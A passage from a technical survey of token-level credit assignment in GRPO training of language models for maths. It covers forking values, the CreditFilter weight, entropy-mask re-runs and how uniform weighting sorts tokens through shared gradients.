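Comparisons should also match the number of training tokens, because runs with equal numbers of steps can differ greatly in computation. Zhao and colleagues report that their method produced longer responses and so trained on 2.1 times as many tokens as DAPO over the same number of steps. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) counts about $6N$ arithmetic operations per token for a training update and about $2N$ for a forward pass alone, where $N$ is the number of model parameters. For two runs of the same model, the ratio of training computation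 is therefore the ratio of token counts. With a mask, the count should include every token the network processes, not only those that contribute to the loss.

Meeting all these conditions takes a lot of compute. If runs differ by about 0.7 points, as in the random-mask comparison, detecting a one-point difference four times out of five takes roughly eight runs per method. Testing uniform weighting, a random mask and the mask under study would therefore take 24 runs. Li and colleagues report 576 GPU-hours for each full-size run, so the comparison would take about 14,000 GPU-hours, roughly what they estimate for their entire study.

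## Weights based on a token's chance of changing the answer

Comparisons with random masks show that some choices of tokens are worse than others, but they don't show how to choose well. Entropy alone is a doubtful rule, because it can be as high at a choice between synonyms as at a choice between two methods of proof. The choice of the next token matters for the reward only if it changes the chance of a correct answer. Zhao and colleagues define a quantity that measures this effect directly, estimate it on one model and turn the result into a token weight called CreditFilter.

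### The forking value

Let $V_t$ be the chance that the model ends with a correct answer, given the prompt and everything it has written before position $t$. Drawing token $o$ changes this chance to $Q(s_t, o)$. The forking value is the variance of the new chance over the tokens the model might draw:

$$\nu_t = \mathrm{Var}_{o \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)}\, Q(s_t, o).$$

Suppose the model is equally likely to write either of two tokens, and goes on to succeed 80% of the time after one and 40% after the other. Both success rates are 0.2 away from their mean of 0.6, so the forking value is 0.2² = 0.04. If both tokens led to success 60% of the time, the forking value would be zero, but the entropy would be the same.

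Summed along a response, the expected forking values equal the variance of the reward. The proof follows the chance of success from start to finish:

1. Write $\delta_t = V_{t+1} - V_t$ for the change that comes with the token at position $t$. The chance starts at $V_1$, the model's success rate on the prompt, and ends at $R$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The changes therefore add up to $R - V_1$.
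2. $V_t$ is the average of $Q(s_t, o)$ over the next token, so $\delta_t$ averages zero at every position, and its average square is $\nu_t$.
3. Squaring the sum of the changes gives the squares $\delta_t^2$ plus cross terms $\delta_t \delta_u$ with $t < u$. By the time the model reaches position $u$, $\delta_t$ is a known number and $\delta_u$ still averages zero, so every cross term averages zero.
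4. Averaging what remains gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nu_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(R - V_1)^2\big] = V_1(1 - V_1).$$

If the model solves a prompt half the time, the forking values in a response add up to 0.25 on average across responses to that prompt, enough for about six forks of 0.04 each. In a response of 10,000 tokens, the average per token is 0.000025, so only a few positions can have a forking value near 0.04. If the model always or never solves the prompt, the total is zero, which matches the zero advantages the prompt gets in GRPO. A single response can have a total above or below the average for its prompt.

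### Fork probability and fork consequence

The variance of a quantity is half the average squared difference between two independent draws of it. Applied to the next token, this splits the forking value into two factors:

$$\nu = C\,\kappa, \qquad C = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2, \qquad \kappa = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,o) - Q(s,o'))^2 \,\big|\, o \neq o'\big].$$

The fork probability $C$ is the chance that two draws of the next token differ. The fork consequence $\kappa$ is half the average squared gap between the two tokens' success rates when the draws differ. $C$ equals the expected squared length of the logit gradient. It can be computed from the softmax probabilities the model already produces, but estimating $\kappa$ requires many continuations.

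If two options have success rates of 0.8 and 0.4, $\kappa$ is 0.08 regardless of how likely each option is. At a 50/50 choice, $C$ is 0.5 and the forking value is 0.04. At a 99/1 choice, $C$ falls to 0.0198 and the forking value to 0.0016, even though the difference in success rates is the same.

Since $\kappa$ is at most one half, the forking value is at most $C/2$, and $C$ is at most the entropy in nats. A position with an entropy below 0.01 nats therefore has a forking value below 0.005. However, high entropy doesn't guarantee a high forking value. Suppose the model writes two coin-flip tokens and the reward depends only on the second. Both positions have the same entropy and a fork probability of 0.5, but the forking value is 0 at the first and 0.25 at the second.

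The answer can also depend on a token with a low forking value. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) measures this dependence by replacing each token in turn with a padding symbol and computing how far the model's distribution over the final answer shifts, which takes one forward pass per token. A digit copied from the question may score high because the rest of the solution relies on it. But if the model would copy the digit correctly every time, the digit's forking value is zero, and training has no choice to improve there.

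### From forking values to weights

The change $\delta_t$ would make an ideal token-level advantage, because using it in place of the shared one leaves the expected gradient the same. It is too expensive to estimate at every position, so Zhao and colleagues ask which non-negative weight brings the shared advantage closest to it in mean square. Among responses that turn out correct, $\delta_t$ averages $\nu_t / V_t$ at a given position, and among wrong ones it averages $-\nu_t/(1-V_t)$. In the example with even odds, two thirds of the correct responses went through the better token. The average change among them is $\tfrac{2}{3}(0.2) - \tfrac{1}{3}(0.2) = 0.067$, which is 0.04/0.6. The best weight is therefore roughly proportional to the forking value. (The method leaves out the factors $1/V_t$ and $1/(1-V_t)$, which barely altered the shape of the curve when Zhao and colleagues measured it.)

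This is a reason to try such a weight, but it doesn't show that the weight improves the update. The calculation minimises the error in the coefficients and ignores the gradients they multiply. Uniform weighting already produces the right gradient on average. In the same example, the average gradient on the better token's logit is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.1$ at even odds and 0.004 at 99/1, a ratio of about 25. Multiplying by the forking value applies that factor a second time, and the expected update is no longer the gradient of the reward. The weight could still help if it removes more noise than it adds bias, but only training can show whether it does.

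### What the forking values look like

Zhao and colleagues estimated forking values on Qwen3-8B-Base by interrupting its responses, trying several next tokens, and finishing each version many times. They ranked the tokens in each response by entropy on a scale $q$ from 0 to 1, with the most uncertain tokens near 0. The first set of measurements covered 24 positions in each of 966 responses, with four candidate tokens per position and eight continuations per token. The second covered fewer positions but tried up to eight tokens at each, with 48 continuations per token. It required generating 2.97 billion tokens for 800 responses, slightly more than they trained on in a full DAPO run, so measuring forking values during training is impractical.

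The table gives results from the second set, with forking values in thousandths. The small negative value is estimation noise.

| Entropy rank within the response | Fork probability, correct | Forking value, correct | Fork probability, wrong | Forking value, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.25% | 0.869 | 8.21 | 0.943 | 1.84 |
| 0.5–1% | 0.796 | 2.55 | 0.897 | 0.55 |
| 5–7.5% | 0.563 | 1.44 | 0.724 | 0.42 |
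| 10–15% | 0.384 | 0.62 | 0.594 | 0.14 |
| 20–30% | 0.169 | 0.40 | 0.389 | 0.05 |
| 40–60% | 0.027 | 0.07 | 0.111 | −0.01 |
| 60–80% | 0.004 | 0.00 | 0.022 | 0.01 |

The fork probability falls roughly exponentially with rank. In the first set of measurements, it halved with every 0.111 increase in rank in correct responses and every 0.155 in wrong ones. In correct responses, the top 10% of ranks held half of the forking value and the top 20% held 68%. This concentration supports the intuition behind the entropy mask better than a list of connecting words does.

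The fork consequence showed no clear trend over most of the range, but in the top 0.25% of tokens (about two per response), it was about six times its average over ranks 2.5% to 20%. For correct responses, this means two different draws typically lead to success rates about 14 percentage points apart in the top 0.25%, compared with about 6 points at lower ranks.

The shape of these curves is better established than their level. In the first set, the estimates added up to 2.4 times the total that the identity requires for correct responses and 3.0 times for wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues use only the shape. They also found the exponential fall in fork probability on seven other models, but the forking values there were too noisy to estimate precisely, and on Qwen3-4B the fitted curve didn't fall with rank.

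### The CreditFilter weight

CreditFilter follows the fork-probability curve and treats the consequence as constant. Its basic weight, or window, is

$$k(q) = \max\big(2^{-q/\lambda},\ \varepsilon\big),$$

with $\lambda = 0.10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for correct responses and $\lambda = 0.14$ and $\varepsilon = 0$ for wrong ones. In a correct response of 20,000 tokens, the most uncertain token has a weight of almost 1, the 2,000th has 0.5, and everything after about the 6,600th has 0.1. In a wrong response the weight keeps falling, to 0.08 at the halfway point and 0.007 at the end. The floor of 0.1 gives correct responses nearly the same average weight as wrong ones, about 0.2.

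Two further parts stabilise training, and the full weight is

$$w_{i,t} = g_i\big[(1-m) + m\,k(q_{i,t})\big].$$

The factor $g_i$ reduces the advantage of correct responses to easy prompts. For a correct response, it equals one minus the fraction of the group that is correct. For a wrong response, it equals one, so the advantage doesn't change. If twelve of sixteen responses are correct, their advantage shrinks from +0.58 to +0.14, while the four wrong ones keep −1.73. With uniform weights, this scaling hardly matters in theory, because the updates from correct and wrong responses point in the same direction on average.

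The method falls back to uniform weights as the number $m$ drops from 1 to 0. The drop begins when the average entropy of the batch reaches 1.5 nats and ends at 3 nats. Zhao and colleagues suspect that when entropy is that high, many uncertain positions are only choices between interchangeable wordings, so the ranking no longer identifies forks. In the main run, $m$ was 1 for 64% of the steps and 0 for 8%.

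A variant, CreditFilter-D, re-estimates the two widths from every batch. Both widths change during training. On checkpoints of the main run, the width for wrong responses had roughly doubled by step 250, and the width for correct ones had halved by step 300.

### Results over three runs

All runs trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 400 steps on DAPO's maths problems, with responses of up to 20,480 tokens. Zhao and colleagues repeated the main comparison with three orderings of the training problems. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the last three checkpoints. The "top-20% window" gives a weight of one to the most uncertain fifth of each response and zero to the rest, and uses the same damping and fallback as CreditFilter.

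| Test | Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | CreditFilter | 87.6 | 83.1 | 87.2 | 86.0 |
| | Top-20% window | 85.4 | 72.2 | 87.7 | 81.7 |
| | DAPO | 83.0 | 85.8 | 66.0 | 78.3 |
| AIME 2024 | CreditFilter | 33.8 | 27.8 | 36.0 | 32.6 |
| | Top-20% window | 38.0 | 29.0 | 37.2 | 34.7 |
| | DAPO | 24.4 | 25.6 | 16.3 | 22.1 |
| AIME 2025 | CreditFilter | 27.7 | 21.7 | 27.9 | 25.8 |
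| | Top-20% window | 28.0 | 23.2 | 27.2 | 26.1 |
| | DAPO | 17.7 | 19.2 | 13.1 | 16.7 |

CreditFilter's average lead over DAPO is 7.7 points on MATH500, 10.5 on AIME 2024 and 9.1 on AIME 2025. The MATH500 lead depends largely on DAPO's third run, which scored 66.0%. Over the other two runs, the lead averages one point. DAPO's standard deviation on MATH500 is 10.7 points, far above the 1.3 points in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, though that paper's runs had a much shorter response limit.

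The AIME results are firmer. On both tests, all six runs that used either window beat all three DAPO runs. If the methods were equivalent, the nine runs would fall in that order one time in 84. The exponential shape has less support, since the plain top-20% window did as well or slightly better on AIME. But CreditFilter generated 17 to 28% fewer tokens than the top-20% window, and it left 5% of its AIME 2024 responses unanswered at the length limit, compared with 12% for that window.

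On the first ordering, CreditFilter also scored 4 to 15 points above two other reweighting methods, STARE and SC-GRPO. STARE adjusts weights to hold entropy near a target, and SC-GRPO weights tokens by how much the model's predictions shift when it is given a correct response. Both comparisons are weak evidence, because STARE's adjustment was active only between steps 10 and 39, and SC-GRPO ran on a base model instead of the post-trained kind it was designed for.

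CreditFilter's run took about 145 hours on 16 H100 GPUs, compared with 70 hours for DAPO, because it trained on about twice as many tokens. To compare the two at equal training tokens, Zhao and colleagues continued the first DAPO run to step 600. At about 4.2 billion training tokens, CreditFilter scored 85.0%, 29.9% and 25.0% on the three tests, and DAPO scored 82.9%, 25.6% and 20.4%. These leads of 2 to 5 points are roughly half as large as those between the same two runs at equal steps.

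Much of CreditFilter's lead also depends on allowing long responses at test time. When Zhao and colleagues cut every response at 4,000 tokens, DAPO was ahead by 4.8 points on MATH500 and 7.4 on AIME 2024. CreditFilter led from 8,000 tokens upwards. Spending the extra tokens on repeated DAPO samples didn't fully close the gap. A majority vote over eight samples scored 87.4%, 30.3% and 21.2% on the three tests, below a single CreditFilter response on each, though only slightly on MATH500.

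### Which parts of the method matter

Zhao and colleagues changed one component at a time, with one run each on the first ordering.

| Run | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CreditFilter | 87.6 | 33.8 | 27.7 |
| Random ranking | 84.9 | 25.5 | 21.7 |
| Ranking across the batch | 82.6 | 26.4 | 19.4 |
| Reversed ranking | 69.4 | 17.6 | 11.9 |
| Widths doubled | 72.2 | 21.8 | 19.0 |
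| No fallback | 84.2 | 32.7 | 23.3 |
| No damping | 79.2 | 30.4 | 22.8 |
| Damping only, uniform weights | 71.3 | 16.8 | 13.8 |
| DAPO | 83.0 | 24.4 | 17.7 |

Reversing the ranking, so that the most confident tokens got the highest weights, reduced entropy to 0.01 nats and did great damage. That result is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

The random ranking is a more informative comparison because it keeps the same set of weights in each response and shuffles only which tokens get them. It beat DAPO by 1 to 4 points and trailed CreditFilter by 2.7 to 8.3, which suggests that most of the gain on AIME comes from ranking tokens by entropy. The random run also trained on far more tokens than DAPO, which suggests that longer training text alone isn't enough to produce CreditFilter's gain.

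The damping-only run complicates this reading. It differs from the random-ranking run in using uniform weights, but the random ranking is reshuffled at every step, so each token in a response gets the same weight on average. The two runs should therefore score about the same, yet the random ranking scored 13.6 points higher on MATH500 and about 8 points higher on each AIME test. Random weights add noise to the updates, and the fallback changes the size of the update only when the weights aren't already uniform. Even so, neither run selects forks, and a gap this large between them shows that a single ablation can't settle much. If damping alone is the baseline, most of CreditFilter's gain on MATH500 would come from the shuffled weights and not from the forks.

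The forking-value measurements also predict the training results poorly. Zhao and colleagues score each set of weights by its squared cosine with the measured forking values. For correct and wrong responses respectively, the scores are 0.61 and 0.64 for CreditFilter, 0.40 and 0.51 for the top-20% window, and 0.57 and 0.48 for the doubled widths. By this measure, the doubled widths should do about as well as the top-20% window, but they did much worse on AIME than any of that window's three runs and matched its weakest run on MATH500.

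Zhao and colleagues also tested what the weighted updates change by training three checkpoints of the CreditFilter run for five more steps, with either the window or uniform weights. The window changed the model's predictions 1.4 to 2.3 times as much as uniform weights did, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new distributions, without moving the parameters further. Although the window puts the weight on likely forks, the extra change was spread over the whole response. The top fifth of ranks accounted for 24 to 36% of the total change with the window and 29 to 37% without it.

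### Ranking within a response or across the batch

The original entropy mask ranks tokens from many responses together, which shifts weight towards the most uncertain responses. If those are mostly wrong, the update mostly lowers the probability of sampled tokens. Ranking tokens within each response instead keeps the same share of tokens from every response.

To isolate this difference, Zhao and colleagues added the 20% rule to their DAPO settings, without damping or fallback. Uniform weights gave 83.0% accuracy on MATH500 and AIME scores of 24.4% and 17.7%. Applying the rule across the batch lowered accuracy on MATH500 to 74.1% and the AIME scores to 19.3% and 14.9%. Applying it within each response gave 82.5% on MATH500 and raised the AIME scores to 32.2% and 26.3%. The within-response version also produced much longer responses, and by the last step a quarter of its AIME 2024 responses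 reached the length limit without giving an answer.

Ranking tokens across responses doesn't have to hurt, although these single runs make ranking within each response look essential. In the same set of experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained the mask with the script that Wang and colleagues released, which also ranks tokens across responses, in small batches of 32. It scored 82.7%, 30.2% and 23.6%, level with DAPO on MATH500 and about 6 points better on both AIME tests. The script differs in several other ways: it recomputes the entropies at every update, averages the loss over the kept tokens, warms up the learning rate, uses stronger weight decay and accepts mathematically equivalent answers. The poor result from the batch-wide cut may therefore be partly due to another setting or to chance.

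Ranking tokens within each response doesn't guarantee a gain either. The entropy mask in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* also selected a fifth of the tokens in each response and did no better than training on all tokens, perhaps because of the short limit on response length.

GMTS takes the opposite approach to the same problem by keeping the ranking across responses and including the advantage in the score. Lv and colleagues based this on a comparison of two responses to one question during DAPO training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Entropy tracked gradient size well within each response, but tokens of similar entropy in different responses had quite different gradients because the advantages differed. Zhao and colleagues didn't include GMTS among their baselines, so it is unclear which remedy works better.

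### Other re-runs of the entropy mask

Jin, Wang and colleagues' *Entropy Is Not Enough* (2026) has the most useful independent re-run because it includes both a random mask and three runs per setting. They used DAPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 vision-language model on text-only maths problems. The average score on AIME 2024 was 19.98% with all tokens, 21.38% with the most uncertain (highest-entropy) fifth and 16.42% with a random fifth. All three entropy-mask runs beat all three random-mask runs, by almost 5 points on average. The entropy mask averaged only 1.4 points more than training on all tokens, and the scores of individual runs overlapped.

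In this experiment, selecting tokens by entropy clearly beat selecting them at random, which *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* had not found. The two studies differ mainly in how well the random mask did. On Qwen3-8B-Base, training on a random fifth of the tokens worked about as well as training on all of them, but here it lowered the score by 3.6 points, or about one AIME problem, and even training on a random 80% lowered it by 2.6 points. When Sang and colleagues trained on a random half of the tokens, a Qwen2.5 model likewise lost much more on AIME 2024 than Qwen3-8B did. Random masking may be more harmful on the older models, though nobody has tested that directly.

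Jin and colleagues also trained the model on questions about images, where the mask lost its advantage. Across five visual benchmarks and three runs, accuracy was 56.5% with all tokens, 56.2% with the most uncertain fifth and 56.0% with a random fifth. They also blurred the images with noise to measure how much each token depends on the image. The entropy mask left out 41% of the most image-dependent fifth of tokens. These tokens often have low entropy because clear visual evidence makes the model confident. Their forking value would be low too, which suggests that a weight based on the model's own uncertainty may undervalue skills that depend on reading images correctly.

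*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the mask as a baseline on two models. The mask scored 0.7 points higher than DAPO on one model and 1.4 points lower on the other. The table gives the accuracy of these re-runs in percent. The figures for Zhao and colleagues are averages over their three tests.

| Re-run | Test | All tokens | Entropy mask | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
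| Jin and colleagues, text | AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 16.4 |
| Jin and colleagues, images | Five visual benchmarks | 56.5 | 56.2 | 56.0 |
| He and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six maths benchmarks | 47.2 | 47.9 | – |
| He and colleagues, DeepScaleR-1.5B | Six maths benchmarks | 55.1 | 53.7 | – |
| Zhao and colleagues, released script | MATH500 and AIME | 41.7 | 45.5 | – |
| Zhao and colleagues, cut across the batch | MATH500 and AIME | 41.7 | 36.1 | – |
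| Zhao and colleagues, cut within responses | MATH500 and AIME | 41.7 | 47.0 | – |

None of these models is larger than 8 billion parameters, so there is no test here of the large gains that Wang and colleagues reported at 14 and 32 billion. At the smaller sizes, the mask sometimes helps and sometimes hurts, and the largest effects come from single runs.

### Why confident positions can hold little credit

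He and colleagues reach a limit similar to the bound on the forking value, using information theory. They ask how the distribution over the next token would change if one already knew whether the response would succeed. By Bayes' rule, knowing the outcome multiplies a token's probability by

$$\frac{P(r \mid s_t, o_t)}{P(r \mid s_t)}.$$

In the earlier example with even odds and success rates of 0.8 and 0.4, learning that the answer was correct raises the better token's probability from 1/2 to 2/3. The average size of this shift, measured as a KL divergence, is the mutual information between the next token and the reward. It obeys

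$$I(o_t; r \mid s_t) = H(o_t \mid s_t) - H(o_t \mid r, s_t) \le H_t,$$

because the entropy that remains after learning the outcome can't be negative. The example gives 0.086 nats at a 50/50 choice, where the ceiling is 0.69, and 0.004 nats at a 99/1 choice, where the ceiling is 0.056.

The ceiling keeps expected credit low at near-certain positions, but it doesn't help to rank the uncertain ones. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats of information, so no token can provide more information than that about it. Entropy above 0.69 nats, which is almost exactly where the top fifth began in Wang and colleagues' sample, therefore doesn't raise the limit any further. Both this bound and the one on the forking value are also averages over draws. If the model draws the 1% token in the 99/1 example, its chance of success falls from 0.80 to 0.40, a bigger change than either option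 causes at even odds. A weight based on entropy shrinks the update from that rare draw as much as the updates from the other 99.

The "signed" part of the analysis also considers the direction of the update. He and colleagues split tokens into uncertain ones, with above-average entropy, and confident ones, with below-average entropy. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one group at a time, separating correct responses from wrong ones. Each figure averages two runs. In correct responses, training on the confident tokens took 5.5 times as many steps as training on the uncertain ones to reach the same AIME 2024 accuracy. Training on the confident tokens also made entropy collapse, and the resulting model did worse than the untrained model when given many attempts per problem. In wrong responses, training on the uncertain tokens led to faster learning and higher accuracy than training on the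 confident ones.

The results are consistent with the bound, but other differences between the groups could also explain them. Only about a quarter of the tokens had above-average entropy, so the groups differed in size, and there were no random masks of the same sizes for comparison. The confident groups also have small gradients, which the optimiser rescales, as it did in the earlier runs that trained only on near-certain tokens.

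Their training method is Hindsight-Aware Policy Optimization. It shares the abbreviation HAPO with Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization, which is a different method by another group. It changes the advantage to

$$\hat{A}^{\text{new}}_{i,t} = \hat{A}_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat{A}_i)\,\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{H_{i,t} - \mu_H}{\sigma_H},\ -\frac{|\hat{A}_i|}{\varphi},\ \frac{|\hat{A}_i|}{\varphi}\Big),$$

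where $\mu_H$ and $\sigma_H$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token entropies in the group. With their settings of $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\varphi = 2$, the added term is at most a tenth of the advantage. Every token's weight therefore lies between 0.9 and 1.1, which is much closer to uniform weighting than to a mask.

With the adjustment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.6% over six maths benchmarks, compared with 47.2% for DAPO, and DeepScaleR-1.5B averaged 57.0%, compared with 55.1% for DAPO. Gains of 1.4 and 1.9 points are surprisingly large for such a small adjustment. The results for other strengths suggest that some of the gain is noise. As $\alpha$ rose from 0.1 to 1, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 48.0%, 48.6%, 47.3%, 47.8%, 47.1% and 47.6%, with no clear trend. He and colleagues chose $\alpha = 0.2$ from this comparison, which used the same benchmarks as the main result.

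## How uniform weighting can sort tokens on its own

CreditFilter and the entropy mask both start from the view that a shared advantage doesn't separate one token from another. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) state this as a theorem in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*: GRPO gives credit to good responses over bad ones, but not to the particular tokens that made them good. This is true of the multiplier on each token's gradient, but an update adds up the gradients of many responses, and a token that several of them share can get a positive push from one and a negative push from another. The net push can therefore differ a lot between tokens even when every weight is one.

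### The average update is already correct

In the example of a fork with even odds, the model succeeds 80% of the time after one token and 40% after the other. With the overall success rate of 60% as the baseline, every token in a correct response gets an advantage of 0.4 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.6. Over many responses, the better token averages 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = +0.2, and the worse one averages −0.2. These averages equal the change in the chance of success that each token causes. Where the choice makes no difference, both options average 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. Uniform weighting therefore gives each token the right credit on average without requiring anyone to identify the forks first.

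The drawback is that these averages are noisy. With sixteen responses, about eight take each option, and at an irrelevant choice the average advantage of those eight has a standard deviation of about 0.17. That is nearly as large as the true signal of 0.2 at the fork, so on a single prompt a filler word can easily look as important as the fork.

He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, extend the argument to tasks where individual steps have their own rewards but those rewards can't be measured. If a response's score is the sum of these hidden rewards, the score alone gives the right gradient on average. Rewards that come before a token don't depend on that token, so they act like a baseline and cancel on average.

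The same reasoning weakens another objection from Mishra and colleagues. In tasks with several turns, GRPO's advantage also counts rewards the model received in earlier turns. This makes it a biased estimate of what a turn achieved, and they derive that the bias grows with each turn. But the bias depends only on what happened before the turn, so it adds noise to the gradient without changing its average.

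The guarantee applies to the plain policy gradient, which GRPO changes in several ways. Comparing a response with a group mean that includes its own reward only shrinks the average gradient, to 15/16 of its size in a group of sixteen. For right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation only changes how much each prompt counts. Clipping introduces bias, but not on the first update from a batch, when every importance ratio is 1.

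Averaging within each response also introduces bias, because each token's weight then depends on how much text follows it. Suppose two tokens both lead to success half the time. After the first, correct responses are 1,000 tokens long and wrong ones 2,000, while after the second, all responses are 1,500 tokens long. With advantages of +1 and −1, the first token's average coefficient is ½ × 1/1,000 − ½ × 1/2,000 = 0.00025, and the second's is zero. Training then favours the first token, although both are equally likely to lead to a correct answer. Dividing by a constant instead, as Dr. GRPO does, avoids this bias.

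### What a weight does to the guarantee

A weight that depends only on the text before a position, such as an entropy mask with a fixed threshold, multiplies the expected gradient at that position by a constant. If each context had its own parameters, the weighted update would still point in a direction that increases expected reward, because the weights would rescale each context's gradient without changing its direction.

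It might no longer be the gradient of anything, however. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, use an example with two steps, each with its own parameter, where success requires the right choice at both. The chance of success is $\sigma(\theta_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Multiplying the first step's term by a constant $w$ gives the update

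$$\big(w\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2),\ \ \sigma(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2)\big).$$

The update can be the gradient of an objective only if the derivative of its first component with respect to $\theta_2$ equals the derivative of its second component with respect to $\theta_1$. Here the two derivatives differ by the factor $w$, so the update is not the gradient of any objective unless $w = 1$. It still raises the chance of success, because both components are positive.

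Because a language model uses the same parameters in every context, unequal weighting can even move a parameter in the wrong direction. If near-certain positions together push a parameter by +3 and uncertain ones push it by −1, the true gradient is +2, but an entropy mask that keeps only the uncertain positions moves the parameter by −1. Imani, Graves and White (2018), in *An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings*, built a small task where incorrect weights cause this problem. Two of the task's three states look identical to the policy, so it must act the same way in both even though they call for different actions. When they trained a nearly optimal policy using exact values, incorrect state weights moved it to a worse solution, while correct weights moved it to the best one.

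Nota and Thomas give a more extreme example, in which one parameter controls every choice. Exact average updates lead to the worst possible policy, with a return of −99 when 99 was possible. Equal weights are wrong in that example because the update ignores future rewards but still counts every step fully. Language models are usually trained without such discounting, and equal weights then give the true gradient. The bias also shrinks as the weights approach the correct ones, and *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) bounds it in proportion to one minus the discount factor. That result concerns discounting, but it suggests that weights between 0.9 and 1.1 do much less harm than a mask.

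If weights depend on the sampled token, even the guarantee for separate parameters no longer holds, because the pushes towards two synonyms no longer cancel. Weighting tokens by their entropy rank within a response causes a subtler version of this problem, because the sampled token affects the entropies of later positions, which in turn affect its own rank.

*ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) describes token weighting as accepting such bias to reduce noise, and compares several weights on Qwen3-1.7B, training only small added adapters. With greedy decoding, uniform weighting did best, solving 62.0% of 200 maths problems, while the other rules with the same size of adapter solved 52.0% to 60.0%. A weight based on falls in entropy did best when the model had four attempts, at 70.0% against 67.5%. Because the comparison used one seed and so few problems, only the largest of these gaps means much.

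### Tokens that responses share

Some sorting happens even within one group of responses, although the argument from averages reveals little about a single update, which may use only eight or sixteen responses per prompt. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove an exact version of this for responses that begin with the same tokens. Each shared token has the same context in every response, so the gradient of its log-probability is also the same, and the token's total contribution to the update depends only on the sum of the responses' advantages.

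If one of four responses is correct, it has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Suppose the correct response and one wrong response share their first 50 tokens. Their advantages on each of those tokens sum to 1.73 − 0.58 = 1.15, or 0.58 per response. This is the same as giving each shared token a reward of 0.5, the average of the two responses' rewards, before computing the advantage. Tokens after the split get +1.73 or −0.58. If all four responses share an opening, the advantages on it sum to zero.

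Sullivan and Koller checked how often this matters in GRPO training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With six responses per prompt, all but twelve of 6,700 groups contained some shared opening. A single shared first token was enough to count, so this figure does not show that much of the text was shared. But the proportion of tokens in shared openings rose substantially during training, as the responses became more alike.

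They also see a flaw in this hidden scoring. An opening shared by three responses counts three times, so if most of those responses fail, training strongly suppresses the opening even when the best response in the group starts with it. Their fix, λ-GRPO, divides each token's term by the number of responses that share it. I don't think the repetition is an error in the gradient, since an opening the model writes more often should count for more. The division weights tokens explicitly and biases the gradient.

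λ-GRPO may still help. On the Qwen model, it averaged 55.8% over five maths benchmarks, compared with 48.4% for ordinary GRPO. In runs with a penalty for moving away from the original model, the averages were 57.4% and 53.9%. On a small Llama model, one average rose by 1.6 points and the other fell slightly. The first Qwen gap is large partly because ordinary GRPO had lowered accuracy below the untrained model's 51.8%.

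### Nearly half the tokens move the wrong way

Most tokens in a long response come after the shared opening, so exact sharing can't explain much of what happens to them. In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose that a looser form of sharing explains much of it. They start from an observation they call token flipping. After single GRPO updates, the log-probabilities of nearly half the tokens in the batch had moved against the sign of their advantage. The fractions of tokens that rose and fell were almost the same in correct and wrong responses, as were the sizes of the changes.

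Yang and colleagues had seen part of this when they found that slightly under half of the likely tokens in correct responses became more likely. Cheng and colleagues add that the flipping mostly disappears when the model trains only on correct responses, so it seems to come from the interaction between correct and incorrect responses. The cut-off for counting a change was only a millionth, so many of the flips may be tiny.

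A first-order expansion shows how other tokens can reverse a token's direction. Write $g_j$ for the gradient of the log-probability of token $j$, $A_j$ for its advantage, $\eta$ for the step size and $N$ for the number of tokens in the batch. One step of plain gradient ascent changes the token's log-probability by about

$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\Big(A_j \|g_j\|^2 + \sum_{k \neq j} A_k \langle g_j, g_k\rangle\Big).$$

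The first term always has the same sign as the token's own advantage. The second adds the influence of every other token, in proportion to how well that token's gradient aligns with $g_j$. Suppose a token from a correct response has an advantage of +1 and a squared gradient length of 1, and the batch holds 100 related tokens whose gradients each have an inner product of 0.1 with its own. If 40 of them have an advantage of +1 and 60 have −1, they contribute 0.1 × (40 − 60) = −2. The total is 1 − 2 = −1, so the token becomes less likely.

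To find out which tokens influence each other, Cheng and colleagues look only at the last layer of the network, which turns the final hidden state $h$ into logits. There the inner product splits into two factors, the similarity of the hidden states and the similarity of the logit gradients:

$$\langle g_j, g_k \rangle \approx \langle h_j, h_k \rangle \,\langle e_{o_j} - p_j,\ e_{o_k} - p_k \rangle.$$

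When both positions drew the same token, with probabilities $p$ and $p'$, they give the second factor as $(1-p)(1-p')$. This is 0.25 if both probabilities are 0.5, 0.0001 (2,500 times smaller) if both are 0.99, and 0.005 if one is 0.5 and the other 0.99. The exact expression also includes the overlap between the two distributions on all other tokens, which doubles the first two values if both positions are a choice between the same two tokens. Strong coupling therefore occurs mainly between copies of the same token that the model drew with low confidence in similar contexts.

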